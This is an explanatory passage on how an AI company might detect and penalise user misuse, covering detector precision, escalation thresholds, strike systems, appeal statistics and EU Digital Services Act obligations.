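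Suppose 500 of the 1,000,000 users are misusing the assistant. Each month the company's detector flags 90% of the misusers and 0.5% of the innocent users. It therefore flags 450 misusers and about 4,998 innocent users, so about eleven of every twelve flagged users have done nothing wrong (a precision of 450 ÷ 5,448, or 8.3%).

Because misuse is rare, a flagged user can be far less than 99.5% likely to be guilty, even if the detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of innocent users.

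The same calculation is easier to extend if it uses odds, because each new piece of evidence adds only one multiplication. Before any flag, the odds that a user is a misuser are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999. A flag is 180 times as common among misusers as among innocent users (90% ÷ 0.5%). Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 180 to 1,999, or about 1 to 11, which is again a probability of 8.3%.

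Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 5,000 users were misusing the assistant instead of 500, the same detector would have a precision of about 47%. A company that finds misuse ten times as common among week-old accounts could therefore act sooner on flags against those accounts, though honest newcomers flagged by mistake would also face action sooner.

OpenAI released an image detector for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at the AI company fal confirmed 72% of the detector's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another early user, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since a case can be real without leading to a ban, and fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags.

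OpenAI also estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. In the invented example, a cut of that size would reduce the number of flagged users to about 2,830, of whom 450 would be misusers. Precision would nearly double, from 8.3% to 16%, but about five out of six flagged users would still be innocent.

A company that buys a detector often doesn't know its error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that without this information, teams set thresholds incorrectly and send reviewers to the wrong cases. A team that knows its detector is weak on certain images can route those images to a human reviewer. The company in the example would need to measure the 90% and 0.5% figures itself before relying on anything that follows.

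### Why a second flag may add little

If the detector's mistakes are independent from month to month, it will flag 90% of the 450 misusers again the next month, or 405, but only 0.5% of the 4,998 innocent users, or 25. Precision among users flagged twice rises to 94%. The second flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 180, from 180:1,999 to 32,400:1,999, or about 16:1.

But the detector tends to repeat its mistakes, because it flags people for what they ask, and most people ask about similar things from one month to the next. Suppose it flags 30% of the innocent users it flagged the first time again because their work looks suspicious. The users flagged twice then include 1,499 innocent people and 405 misusers, a precision of only 21%. The likelihood ratio of the second flag falls from 180 to 3.

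The 30% could easily come from a small group of specialists. If 6,000 of the innocent users do security or biology work, and the detector flags half of them every month but only 0.2% of everyone else, it still flags about 0.5% of innocent users overall. In the first month it flags around 3,000 specialists and 2,000 others. In the second it flags 1,500 of those specialists again, but only about four of the others.

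Nearly all the innocent people with two flags are therefore specialists, so this is the realistic case for a security researcher or a biologist. A penetration tester, for example, asks about break-ins as part of the job. The company already knows from the first flag that this user asks such questions, so the second adds little new information.

Further flags raise the probability of misuse only slowly. Among specialists, the detector flags misusers 1.8 times as often as innocent people (90% ÷ 50%), so a third consecutive month of flags raises the probability to about 33%, and it takes eight consecutive months to pass 90%. If the detector flagged innocent testers as often as misusers, no number of flags would distinguish the two groups.

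Automated work can produce even more repetition, as may have happened with the moderation bot in the unverified forum post *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*. A bot normally sends its instructions with every message it checks, so one misunderstood sentence in them could set off hundreds of flags that amount to one piece of evidence. The company should likewise count the three requests from the man with the server as one flag.

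Allowing more time for the second flag lowers precision. If the company acted on any two flags within a year, and everyone kept behaving the same way, almost all 6,000 specialists would qualify, along with about 260 other innocent people. All 500 misusers would qualify too, but precision would be about 7%, slightly lower than for a single flag in a single month. Unconfirmed flags should therefore lapse within a month or two.

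Another flag from the same detector is much less useful than evidence of a different kind, such as a link to a known criminal network, a stolen password, or a user's failure to show permission when asked. An innocent security researcher triggers the detector repeatedly but is unlikely to share a payment card with a ransomware gang.

### When to climb a rung

Whether 21% is enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. An innocent person loses a few minutes to a warning but may lose their work if they are banned.

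Let *p* be the probability that the user is a misuser. Let *C* be the added cost to an innocent user of moving up one rung, and *B* the added harm that the move prevents if the user is guilty. On average, moving up prevents *p* × *B* of harm and does (1 − *p*) × *C* of damage. It is worth doing when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

The table applies this rule to invented costs and benefits, measured in the same arbitrary points.

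| Rung | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if guilty | Added cost | Added harm prevented | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Throttling | 5 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Suspension | 50 | 80 | 45 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Ban | 400 | 120 | 350 | 40 | 0.90 |

The rule uses added costs because the company is always choosing between neighbouring rungs. Compared with doing nothing, throttling is worthwhile at any probability above 5 ÷ 45, or 0.11. But between 0.11 and 0.17 a warning is better, because it prevents half as much harm at a fifth of the cost.

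After one flag, the probability that the user is misusing the model is 0.083, which justifies only a warning. After two flags, the probability is 0.94 assuming the flags' errors are independent, and the company should ban the user. Assuming the errors are correlated, it is 0.21, and the company should only throttle the account.

If the company wrongly assumed that flags were independent, it would ban 1,499 innocent people to remove 405 misusers. By its own numbers, those bans would prevent 48,600 points of harm but inflict almost 600,000 on innocent users.

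Nobody knows the correct point values, and managers may disagree about them by a factor of ten. It can be easier to ask managers how many innocent people they would accept suspending in order to suspend ten misusers. A suspension threshold of 0.53 corresponds to about nine, and a ban threshold of 0.90 corresponds to about one innocent person banned for every ten misusers. If a manager finds nine wrongful suspensions outrageous, the table assigns too few points to suspending an innocent person.

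A suspension also harms some customers more than others. For a clinic that depends on the assistant, it might do 500 points of harm instead of 50, which would raise the threshold for suspending the clinic to 0.93. If most banned users return the same day with a $5 account, a ban might prevent only 85 points of harm instead of 120, which would raise the threshold for a ban to 0.99. The company would then do better to spend its effort on detecting the new accounts.

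### Offences that start higher up

The thresholds are lower for more severe misuse because enforcement prevents more harm. If the misuse in the example did ten times as much harm, the threshold for suspension would fall from 0.53 to 0.10 and the threshold for a ban from 0.90 to 0.47. A single flag, which puts the probability of misuse at 0.083, would then justify throttling. If the harm were a hundred times as great, the ban threshold would fall to 0.08 and the company would ban everyone after their first flag, including 4,998 innocent people.

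That last result is a reason to be wary of applying the rule mechanically. It also assumes that the most harmful kinds of misuse are as common as the rest, but they are usually much rarer. If there were five misusers instead of 500, fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be guilty. Even if the harm were a hundred times as great, the first flag would then justify only a warning. For the rarest and worst offences, it makes sense to block the request immediately, which requires little certainty about the user, and to have someone read the conversation at once.

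Enforcement can also start with a more severe penalty when an offence has few innocent explanations, such as a request for ransomware to use against a named hospital. TSPA notes that automated tools make fewer mistakes on clearly defined kinds of abuse with few grey areas. Other offences get a more severe first penalty because a warning would only tip off the offender.

OpenAI's handling of child sexual abuse material shows how a company can adjust the penalty it starts with. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), when direct users uploaded such material or made requests involving it, OpenAI reported every case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and immediately banned the account. When the user belonged to another developer's app, OpenAI first gave the developer a chance to ban that user, and banned the developer only if a persistent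 pattern continued.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, of November 16, 2026, introduced a milder first penalty for some cases. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and where to get help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, then closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

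The 2025 rule concerned people who generate or upload the material, and the new warnings concern people who look for it, so OpenAI may apply both. OpenAI's help page on account actions still lists child exploitation among the grounds for permanent closure. Even the milder response starts with a much more severe penalty than the usual first warning, which leaves the account working.

Starting with a pause seems reasonable because some people who search for such material may still accept help, and a ban would end the company's only contact with them. OpenAI developed the approach with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and with two academics who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. A pause also does less damage than a ban when the flag is wrong, for example when the person is a survivor describing what happened to them. OpenAI, Anthropic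 and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

Social media shows the risk of having only two levels of enforcement. In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with the ban in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*.

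But the Board criticised how Meta reached that decision. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, yet these restrictions only stopped it from broadcasting live. The account had nearly enough strikes for automatic removal. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

For an "egregious" violation, Meta could either disable an account permanently or let its strikes accumulate. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the Oversight Board thought that a long but temporary suspension might be fairer where there are mitigating circumstances. It also found the difference between "severe" violations, which earn strikes, and "egregious" ones, which can end an account immediately, unclear and often contradictory. An AI company can avoid these problems by listing the offences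 that skip the lower penalties, with examples, and by including at least one heavy but temporary penalty.

### Conditions that no score can override

The discussion so far treats enforcement as a matter of probabilities and consequences. Some people think certain conditions must hold before a company acts, however high the score. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) formalizes this view, using an automated account suspension as the example.

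Lavi compares two ways of deciding whether to act. A scoring system gives each signal a weight, adds them up and acts if the total passes a threshold, so strong signals can make up for a missing one. The alternative is to act only if every condition on a list holds. If one fails, the system can wait, pass the case to a person or ask for more information.

Suppose five signals count equally towards a suspension: repeated flags, similarity to known abuse, the detector's confidence, past suspicious activity, and whether a person has read the conversation. Each scores between 0 and 1, and the company suspends users whose average exceeds 0.7. An account that scores 0.9 on the first four and 0 on the last averages 0.72, so the company suspends the user even though nobody has read the conversation. If the company required human review instead of averaging it with the other signals, the missing review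 would stop the suspension.

Lavi proves that the two systems can disagree in this way, and that adjusting the weights doesn't fix the problem unless one condition is weighted so heavily that it acts as a veto. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that vetoes lead to better decisions, and Lavi deliberately leaves open which conditions a company should require.

A defender of scoring could argue that human review matters only because it changes the probability of guilt, so it belongs in the calculation. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real misuse and wrongly confirm 5% of innocent cases. A confirmation after two correlated flags then raises the probability from 21% to 83%, which is enough for a suspension but not for a ban. A second reviewer who reads the same text may repeat the first one's mistake, much as the detector repeated its own, so a ban should need new evidence as well.

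But the reply assumes that the company has the right numbers. In the example, the choice between banning and throttling depended entirely on whether flags were independent, and a company could easily get that wrong without noticing. A required review protects users against errors in the calculation. It also gives them a reason to accept the outcome, since someone has at least considered their side.

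Xbox applies a condition of this kind to players' reports. However many arrive, they don't lead to a penalty unless its safety team finds a report accurate (Xbox, 2023). This stops a group from getting someone it dislikes penalised by sending hundreds of false reports, which could easily inflate a score. The Oversight Board makes a weaker request, that platforms prioritise human review of borderline cases when users appeal.

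Requiring human review lets a real misuser keep his account until a reviewer reaches the case. In the meantime, the company can limit the damage by blocking dangerous requests and throttling the account, neither of which needs a person's approval. It seems right to require human review before a ban or any suspension longer than a day, and to let software impose milder or shorter measures.

### Strikes and when they expire

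Only confirmed violations should count as strikes, because strikes record how often someone has misused the service, not how likely it is that they did.

Large platforms publish detailed strike rules. YouTube usually gives only a warning for a first violation. The warning expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course on the rule and does not break it again in that time. The next violation results in a strike and a one-week ban on uploading. A second strike within 90 days results in a two-week ban, and after a third, YouTube may terminate the channel. It can also terminate a channel for severe abuse without any warning.

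Meta's strikes last a year, according to *Counting strikes*. Under *Restricting accounts*, one strike brings a warning, two to six bring limits on particular features, and further strikes stop a Facebook user from posting for one day, then three, seven and 30 days. Violating the more severe policies can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. But *Disabling accounts* says that after five strikes a user may face 30-day restrictions or lose the account, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. A user with six strikes could reasonably be unsure whether to expect limits on some features, a 30-day restriction or the loss of the account.

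Xbox gives more strikes for worse conduct. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's new online rules give cheaters and trolls 7 second chances* reports that swearing or cheating earns one strike and hate speech three. Two strikes lead to a one-day suspension and four to a seven-day suspension. Eight strikes block messaging, multiplayer and other social features for a year, though players can still play alone and keep what they have bought. Strikes last six months, according to Xbox's *Community standards*, which reserve permanent suspension for severe violations and failed attempts at correction.

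How long a strike stays on record matters as much as the number of strikes allowed. The last row of the table shows someone who breaks a minor rule every seven weeks and is caught each time.

| | YouTube | Meta | Xbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike lasts | 90 days | One year | Six months |
| First violation | Usually a warning | Usually a warning | One or more strikes |
| Heaviest step for repeated violations | Possible removal at three strikes | Possible removal after five strikes | One year without social features at eight strikes |
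| Most strikes the seven-weekly offender ever has at once | Two | Eight | Four |

On YouTube, this person could keep offending indefinitely, as long as no single violation was severe. On Meta's platforms, they would risk losing the account within a year. On Xbox, they would repeatedly be suspended for seven days, but never longer. If they used hate speech instead of swearing, their third offence would bring them to nine strikes and a year's suspension. Weighting strikes by severity provides the marginal deterrence that Stigler argued for.

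Meta also has rules to stop one event from counting several times. If it removes several posts at once without notifying the user about each, it may treat them as a single strike. It does not count most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or severe ones in posts more than four years old. An AI company could similarly give at most one strike for everything a user did before receiving notice.

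People have more reason to improve if their strikes expire or can be cleared early. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes an exercise that lets users remove a first strike under many of Meta's policies. Millions of people have done so, but we don't know from this whether they broke fewer rules afterwards. Xbox reports that fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension in 2022 and that only a third of those received a second. It concludes that players usually stop breaking the rules after one penalty, but some may have stopped playing or opened new accounts.

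A fixed expiry date has an obvious weakness, because a strike counts in full one day and not at all the next. A decay formula removes the jump by letting each strike fade:

*Score* = sum of *w* × (½)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Here *w* is the strike's weight, *t* is the number of days since the violation, and *h* is the half-life, the time a strike takes to lose half its value. With a half-life of 90 days, three strikes of weight 1 from today, 90 days ago and 180 days ago add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.75.

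Suppose the company bans anyone whose score passes 2.5. Someone with three violations in one month would be banned, with a score of about 2.7. The person who offends every seven weeks would be banned on the fifth violation, while the score of someone who offends once a year would stay close to 1. This treats persistent offenders more sensibly than the 90-day rule.

A decaying score is also harder to explain, because a user can understand "your strike expires on June 4" far more easily than a score of 1.75. The company would also have to keep the evidence for as long as a strike counts, and with this half-life a strike still has a tenth of its value after 300 days. For a small company, a fixed six-month strike is probably the better choice. The user who offends every seven weeks would still be caught at a third live strike, and the company would have to keep the text only for confirmed violations.

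### Reviewers' time

In the example, the detector produces 5,448 flags a month. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing all of them takes 908 hours. A full-time reviewer might manage 120 hours of reviews a month, so the company would need eight reviewers, who would spend most of their time clearing innocent users. Reviewing only the 1,904 correlated second flags would take about 317 hours and need three reviewers.

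This is a practical reason to let software send the first warning, provided that the warning carries no strike. It would reach almost 5,000 innocent people in the first month, so it should be worded as a question. Many specialists would get it repeatedly and soon find it insulting, so the company should stop sending it to anyone who has already given a good explanation of the same kind of work.

When a team has too few reviewers even for the second flags, it should rank cases by the probability of misuse times the harm a review could prevent, divided by the minutes the review takes. Sorting by confidence alone puts the clearest cases first, and these may be trivial. Reviewing a case with a 21% chance of preventing 40 points of harm prevents an expected 8.4 points, while reviewing one with a 2% chance of preventing 5,000 prevents an expected 100. If both reviews take ten minutes, the reviewer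 should start with the second case, even though it is less likely to be misuse.

If every request blocked by a wide safety margin opened a case, reviewers would have more cases than they could handle. When the queue is too long, the company should raise the threshold for opening a case and let low-risk flags lapse. Banning people automatically to clear the backlog would punish innocent users for the company's understaffing.

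### A model ladder

The ladder below combines these rules for the invented company. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to plan safeguards early, before the product becomes too complex to add them easily, and the same advice applies to a ladder. The percentages come from the worked example, so another company would have to use its own. The man with the server is in the second row.

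| Trigger | Evidence | Action | Who decides | Duration | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a request | One automated result | Withhold the dangerous part; log it | Software | That request only | Reword or explain the request |
| First flag on an account | About 8% likely to be misuse | Warning without a strike; ask for the purpose | Software | Lapses after one month | Explanation or proof of permission |
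| Second flag within a month | About 21% likely, if flags are correlated | Throttle; switch off the risky tool; open a review | Software, then a reviewer | Three days, unless the reviewer extends it | Reviewer dismisses the flags, or the user shows permission |
| First confirmed violation | A person has read the conversation and considered innocent explanations | Strike and suspension | One reviewer | One day; the strike lasts six months | Access returns automatically |
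| Second confirmed violation while a strike is live | New conduct, with a sign that the user saw the earlier notice | Another strike and a longer suspension | One reviewer | Seven days; the strike lasts six months | Access returns automatically |
| Third live strike, or one confirmed grave offence | New evidence beyond repeated flags | Ban; check linked accounts separately | Two reviewers | Permanent; if there are mitigating circumstances, 90 days | Appeal |
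| Attempt to find child sexual abuse material | High-confidence flag | Block, warn and pause the account; offer specialist help; report where the law requires it | Software, then a trained reviewer the same day | 24 hours; longer or permanent if the reviewer confirms a serious violation | Access returns automatically, or at once if the flag was false |
| Signs that someone is in serious danger | Both sides of the whole conversation | Block dangerous help; refer to the police if the threat is credible | Senior reviewer with a relevant expert | Until they have assessed the danger | Restore access and correct the referral if it was mistaken |

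## Notice, appeals and legal duties

The coding company will sanction some innocent users, however carefully it sets its thresholds. Suppose a reviewer decides that the man with the server is an intruder and suspends him, when the server's owner had hired him to test it. To clear his record, he has to learn of the decision, understand it, and reach someone who can change it.

### From notice to a corrected detector

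OpenAI puts the appeal link in the email that announces the sanction, so a user whose email went to spam misses the link too. It has a separate form for people who cannot open the email and directs people who never received the email to its support desk. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form. This shows that the person appealing controls the account, but it shuts out anyone who can no longer log in.

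The notice may also contain too little detail for the user to respond to. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. The company asks people who appeal to explain why the decision was a mistake, which is hard if they don't know which conversation it concerns. The tester could waste his appeal defending a question about malware that hadn't led to the decision.

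A user accused of misuse needs a copy of the conversation to answer the accusation and to save his work. Anthropic offers data export and account deletion on the same screen as the appeal form. It can restrict the export depending on the violation, so some users may be unable to see the text they have to explain. It is safer to appeal before deleting anything, because a user without an account probably can't get back to the form.

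An appeal may be decided too late to shorten a suspension. Anthropic warns that its response times are longer than normal, and neither company promises to reply by a deadline. If the tester's suspension lasts a day and the reply takes a week, a successful appeal would only remove the strike.

Appeals should be reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. OpenAI reported for 2024 that a person reviews appeals against account terminations, and that the underlying violations had typically already been reviewed manually. It did not say whether the appeal must go to a different person. A reviewer who starts with a colleague's verdict may just agree with it, so it would be better to read the conversation and the user's explanation before seeing the verdict.

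If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore the tester's access, tools and saved chats and delete the strike. It should also record that he has permission, or the same detector may flag him again. The mistake has probably affected other people too. If a rule wrongly flags the instructions given to moderation bots, for example, the company should review every account it sanctioned under that rule and restore the innocent ones without waiting for their owners to appeal.

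When a provider locks out an organisation over one member's activity, the people who appeal may not know what that member did. If the provider can use its logs to trace the requests to one login or API key, it can block that login or key and restore everyone else's access while it investigates. Otherwise, it should at least tell an administrator the time and nature of the activity so that the organisation can look for the source.

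### How to read Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic has published bans, appeals and successful appeals ("overturns") for four half-years. The last two columns follow from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
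| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic banned more accounts in late 2024 than in the following six months. Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while the number of overturned bans that Anthropic reported grew about 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000.

Overturn figures don't reveal how often a provider bans accounts by mistake, so they don't show that Anthropic's error rate tripled to 11%. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them by mistake. A fifth of the innocent users appeal, along with 3% of the guilty ones, which makes 3,850 appeals. Among those who appeal, reviewers restore the accounts of 80% of the innocent users and, by mistake, 5% of the guilty ones. The provider then reports 942 overturns, which is 24% of appeals and 0.9%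 of bans, although its true error rate is 5%.

Worse notices would make this provider's bans look more accurate. If so many of its emails failed to arrive that only 2% of the innocent users appealed, the overturn rate would fall from 24% to under 8%, even though the provider had banned the same people.

Anthropic's bans also cover very different cases. Someone banned for opening an account in an unsupported country may have no defence, and the owner of a thousand fake accounts may not bother to appeal. Appeals per ban hardly changed with the ten million extra bans, but they should have dropped if most of those bans had fallen on accounts that nobody missed. Many of the extra accounts may therefore have belonged to people who wanted them back, although resellers can appeal too.

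The jump in overturns may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that its reviewers became more careful or more lenient. A few large batches of wrongful bans could also have contributed. In January 2026, Anthropic's abuse filters banned some users of outside coding tools, and in April it wrongly suspended the accounts at Belo. Anthropic reversed both decisions but does not say whether it counts such reversals as appeal overturns, or whether the overturns in one period include appeals from the period before.

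Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts in six months. Reviewing 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each, the time the coding company allows for a careful review, would take about 92 reviewers the whole half-year. A provider has to audit a random sample of unappealed bans to estimate how many are wrong.

### What others publish

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals. It lists the company's child safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, 28 of them emergencies. OpenAI publishes more in its European reports, but the suspension count there overstates how many people lost access. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company includes warnings under suspensions of service and counts each action separately when it takes several against the same content.

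Social media companies reverse a far larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that its social network Tumblr approved 42% of appeals by European users in late 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates. These figures don't prove that Anthropic rejects too many appeals, because they cover removed posts as well as accounts, and a reviewer can recheck one post much more easily than a pattern of behaviour.

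Independent review of account suspensions has mostly failed for lack of evidence. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about six social networks, but its decisions do not bind them. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts by March 2026. In each case, the centre asked the platform for the last piece of content that had supposedly broken the rules. It got what it needed in fewer than 150 cases and overturned the suspension in 35% of those.

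Sometimes the platforms said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes they sent only the text of the user's profile. When a platform sends nothing usable, the centre can rule for the user by default, but that ruling doesn't show whether the suspension was justified, and the platform may ignore it. An AI company that wants outside review of its bans would have to keep the evidence and agree in advance to hand it over. It would also need to send the whole conversation, because the last message alone may look much worse or much better than it was.

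### Does a fair process reduce misuse?

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people more readily accept an authority's decisions, even unwelcome ones, when they think the process was fair. A clear explanation helps innocent users appeal, and on this view it should also make guilty users more willing to follow the rules.

The best-known online test is *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert. It examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were given an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from humans, which is encouraging for a company that cannot write to each user individually.

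But moderators chose when to explain their decisions. If they did so more often for newcomers who seemed well-meaning, those users might have improved anyway. The finding also concerns public posts, many of which broke minor rules of a particular forum. It supports explaining rules to careless users, but it is weak evidence of how a fraudster would use an explanation.

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) makes the harshest criticism of opaque enforcement. Grimm describes three occasions on which software penalised him. He judges each by whether he had a voice, could act for himself and kept his dignity, and by whether the company was neutral and trustworthy. The title compares a suspended account to exile in a penal colony, where punishment is out of others' sight.

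In July 2022, Grimm's first request to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. He got a warning that the request might not follow the content policy and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. The warning did not specify a rule. The policy had eleven broad categories, including political content, so he could only guess what to change. Grimm especially objects that OpenAI threatened suspension while admitting that the warning might be mistaken.

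Twitter had given him a much better notice in October 2021, after he wrote that he looked forward to oil executives facing the death penalty for genocide. It named the rule, and he easily found the passage that applied. The appeal process was weaker. The form seemed to limit him to the length of a tweet, and three days later Twitter rejected the appeal with a template whose blanks had not been filled in. He appealed again through another form, heard nothing for three weeks, gave up and deleted the tweet.

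His account stayed locked throughout the appeal, though deleting the tweet at the start would have restored it within hours. An AI company creates the same pressure to give in if it offers to restore a user's access immediately in return for an admission. It would be fairer to let a suspension expire on schedule whether or not the user appeals, and to decide about the strike afterwards.

Grimm's evidence is his own experience, which he does not claim is typical. He is also openly angry, and counts nine injustices in the DALL·E 2 case alone, some of them fairly minor. OpenAI has since introduced reviews of warnings. His account is still useful because it describes a procedure from the user's side and shows that a sensible written policy had little effect on how Twitter treated him.

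### How much to tell an offender

Enforcement teams reply that detailed reasons help offenders adapt. If a company tells a scammer that it linked his accounts through a payment card, he will use different cards next time.

This is a good argument for keeping detection methods secret, but a weaker one for not telling users what they did. The tester needs the same details that a useful warning gives, but not the detector's score or threshold. An attacker already knows what he asked for, so repeating it tells him little except that the company noticed.

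It is hard to explain a ban without revealing the evidence when the evidence is the user's link to other people. Suppose a company bans a student because she shares an internet connection with a fraud gang. She cannot contest the ban if she is told only that her account is connected to fraud, but naming the connection would warn the gang. An independent reviewer could test the evidence on her behalf without showing her the details. A company that offers no such review should be more reluctant to ban anyone on secret evidence.

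### What the Digital Services Act requires

European Union law requires parts of this procedure. The Digital Services Act (DSA) distinguishes hosting services, which store information for their users, from online platforms, which also make that information public at the user's request. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely, to companies that handle personal data.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duty |
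|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services of any size | Give specific reasons for a restriction |
| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms, except small companies | Handle complaints free of charge |
| DSA, Article 23 | Online platforms, except small companies | Suspend frequent offenders after a warning |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies that make important decisions about people by software alone | Offer human review, where such decisions are allowed at all |

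Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the company to give the user its reasons by the time the restriction starts. These must include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, the duration where relevant, any use of automated tools and the ways to contest the decision. The reasons must be precise enough for the user to contest the decision effectively, but only as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. The company can therefore probably withhold a detector's threshold.

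The article covers suspending or ending a service "in whole or in part", so withdrawing one model for a week may count. Its list does not include warnings that restrict nothing. The duty also applies only when the company objects to information the user provided, so it may not cover a ban for opening an account in the wrong country. Companies do not have to give reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, or to people for whom they have no electronic contact details.

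Article 20 gives users at least six months from the notice to complain, so the company should keep the evidence for each sanction until that period has ended and any complaint is resolved. Users can admit the violation and still complain that the penalty is too heavy. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, and software alone cannot make it. The article does not require the reviewer to be different from the person who made the original decision.

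Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a prior warning. Platforms must weigh the number of violations, their share of everything the user provided, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Ten illegal items out of twenty therefore count for more than ten out of 10,000. Platforms must also publish their policy with examples, which would rule out enforcement steps that users cannot see.

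Article 23 covers only clearly illegal content, so it does not require a warning before every penalty. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms. Those terms can allow immediate bans for serious offences, but the platform still has to explain the bans and hear complaints.

The same article lets a platform stop processing complaints from someone who frequently files baseless ones, again after a warning. OpenAI similarly tells users it may act against those who misuse its complaints process. OpenAI should make clear that losing an appeal is not in itself misuse, or honest people may be afraid to appeal.

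### Which parts of a chatbot it covers

A public forum or a directory of user-built chatbots fits the definition of an online platform fairly well, but a private conversation does not, because nobody else sees it. If the company stores the chat for the user, that might still count as hosting, in which case Article 17 would apply but Articles 20 and 23 would not.

Anthropic states in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall under the DSA. The report's overview does not list these aspects, but it describes blocking illegal web addresses through an outside search provider. It places some of Claude's built-in safety protections outside the law's scope. The 2025 report therefore does not cover all of Anthropic's enforcement in Europe, and its figures should not be compared directly with the worldwide ban totals.

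OpenAI's 2025 report has a broader scope, covering ChatGPT itself, its search function, its directory of custom chatbots, OpenAI's developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI also tells users that they can challenge certain decisions under Article 20. But a company may report on a feature out of caution, so this does not settle whether a court would apply every article to an ordinary chat.

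The biggest change in 2026 came on August 31, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, mental health and fundamental rights by January 2027.

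The chat function's status under the DSA remains unresolved. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. The paper argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to include it in its risk assessment.

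Even that would not by itself give a banned user a right to appeal, because Article 20 applies to online platforms, not search engines. The designation may help outsiders more than banned users. OpenAI will have to report on its moderation at least every six months, including the number of complaints and the accuracy of its automated tools. The law requires figures on reversed decisions only from online platforms, so OpenAI may not have to give them for its search engine. Approved researchers can also request data to study serious risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. Anthropic reported that its European user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below the 45 million threshold.

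A legal duty to provide a form does not guarantee a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's European form for reporting content with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports were about ChatGPT's answers and were not appeals, so they don't show how OpenAI treats banned users.

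The company with the coding assistant is exempt from Articles 20 and 23 if it has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million. It would still have to give reasons if its assistant counts as a hosting service, which the company would be prudent to assume.

### Decisions made by software alone

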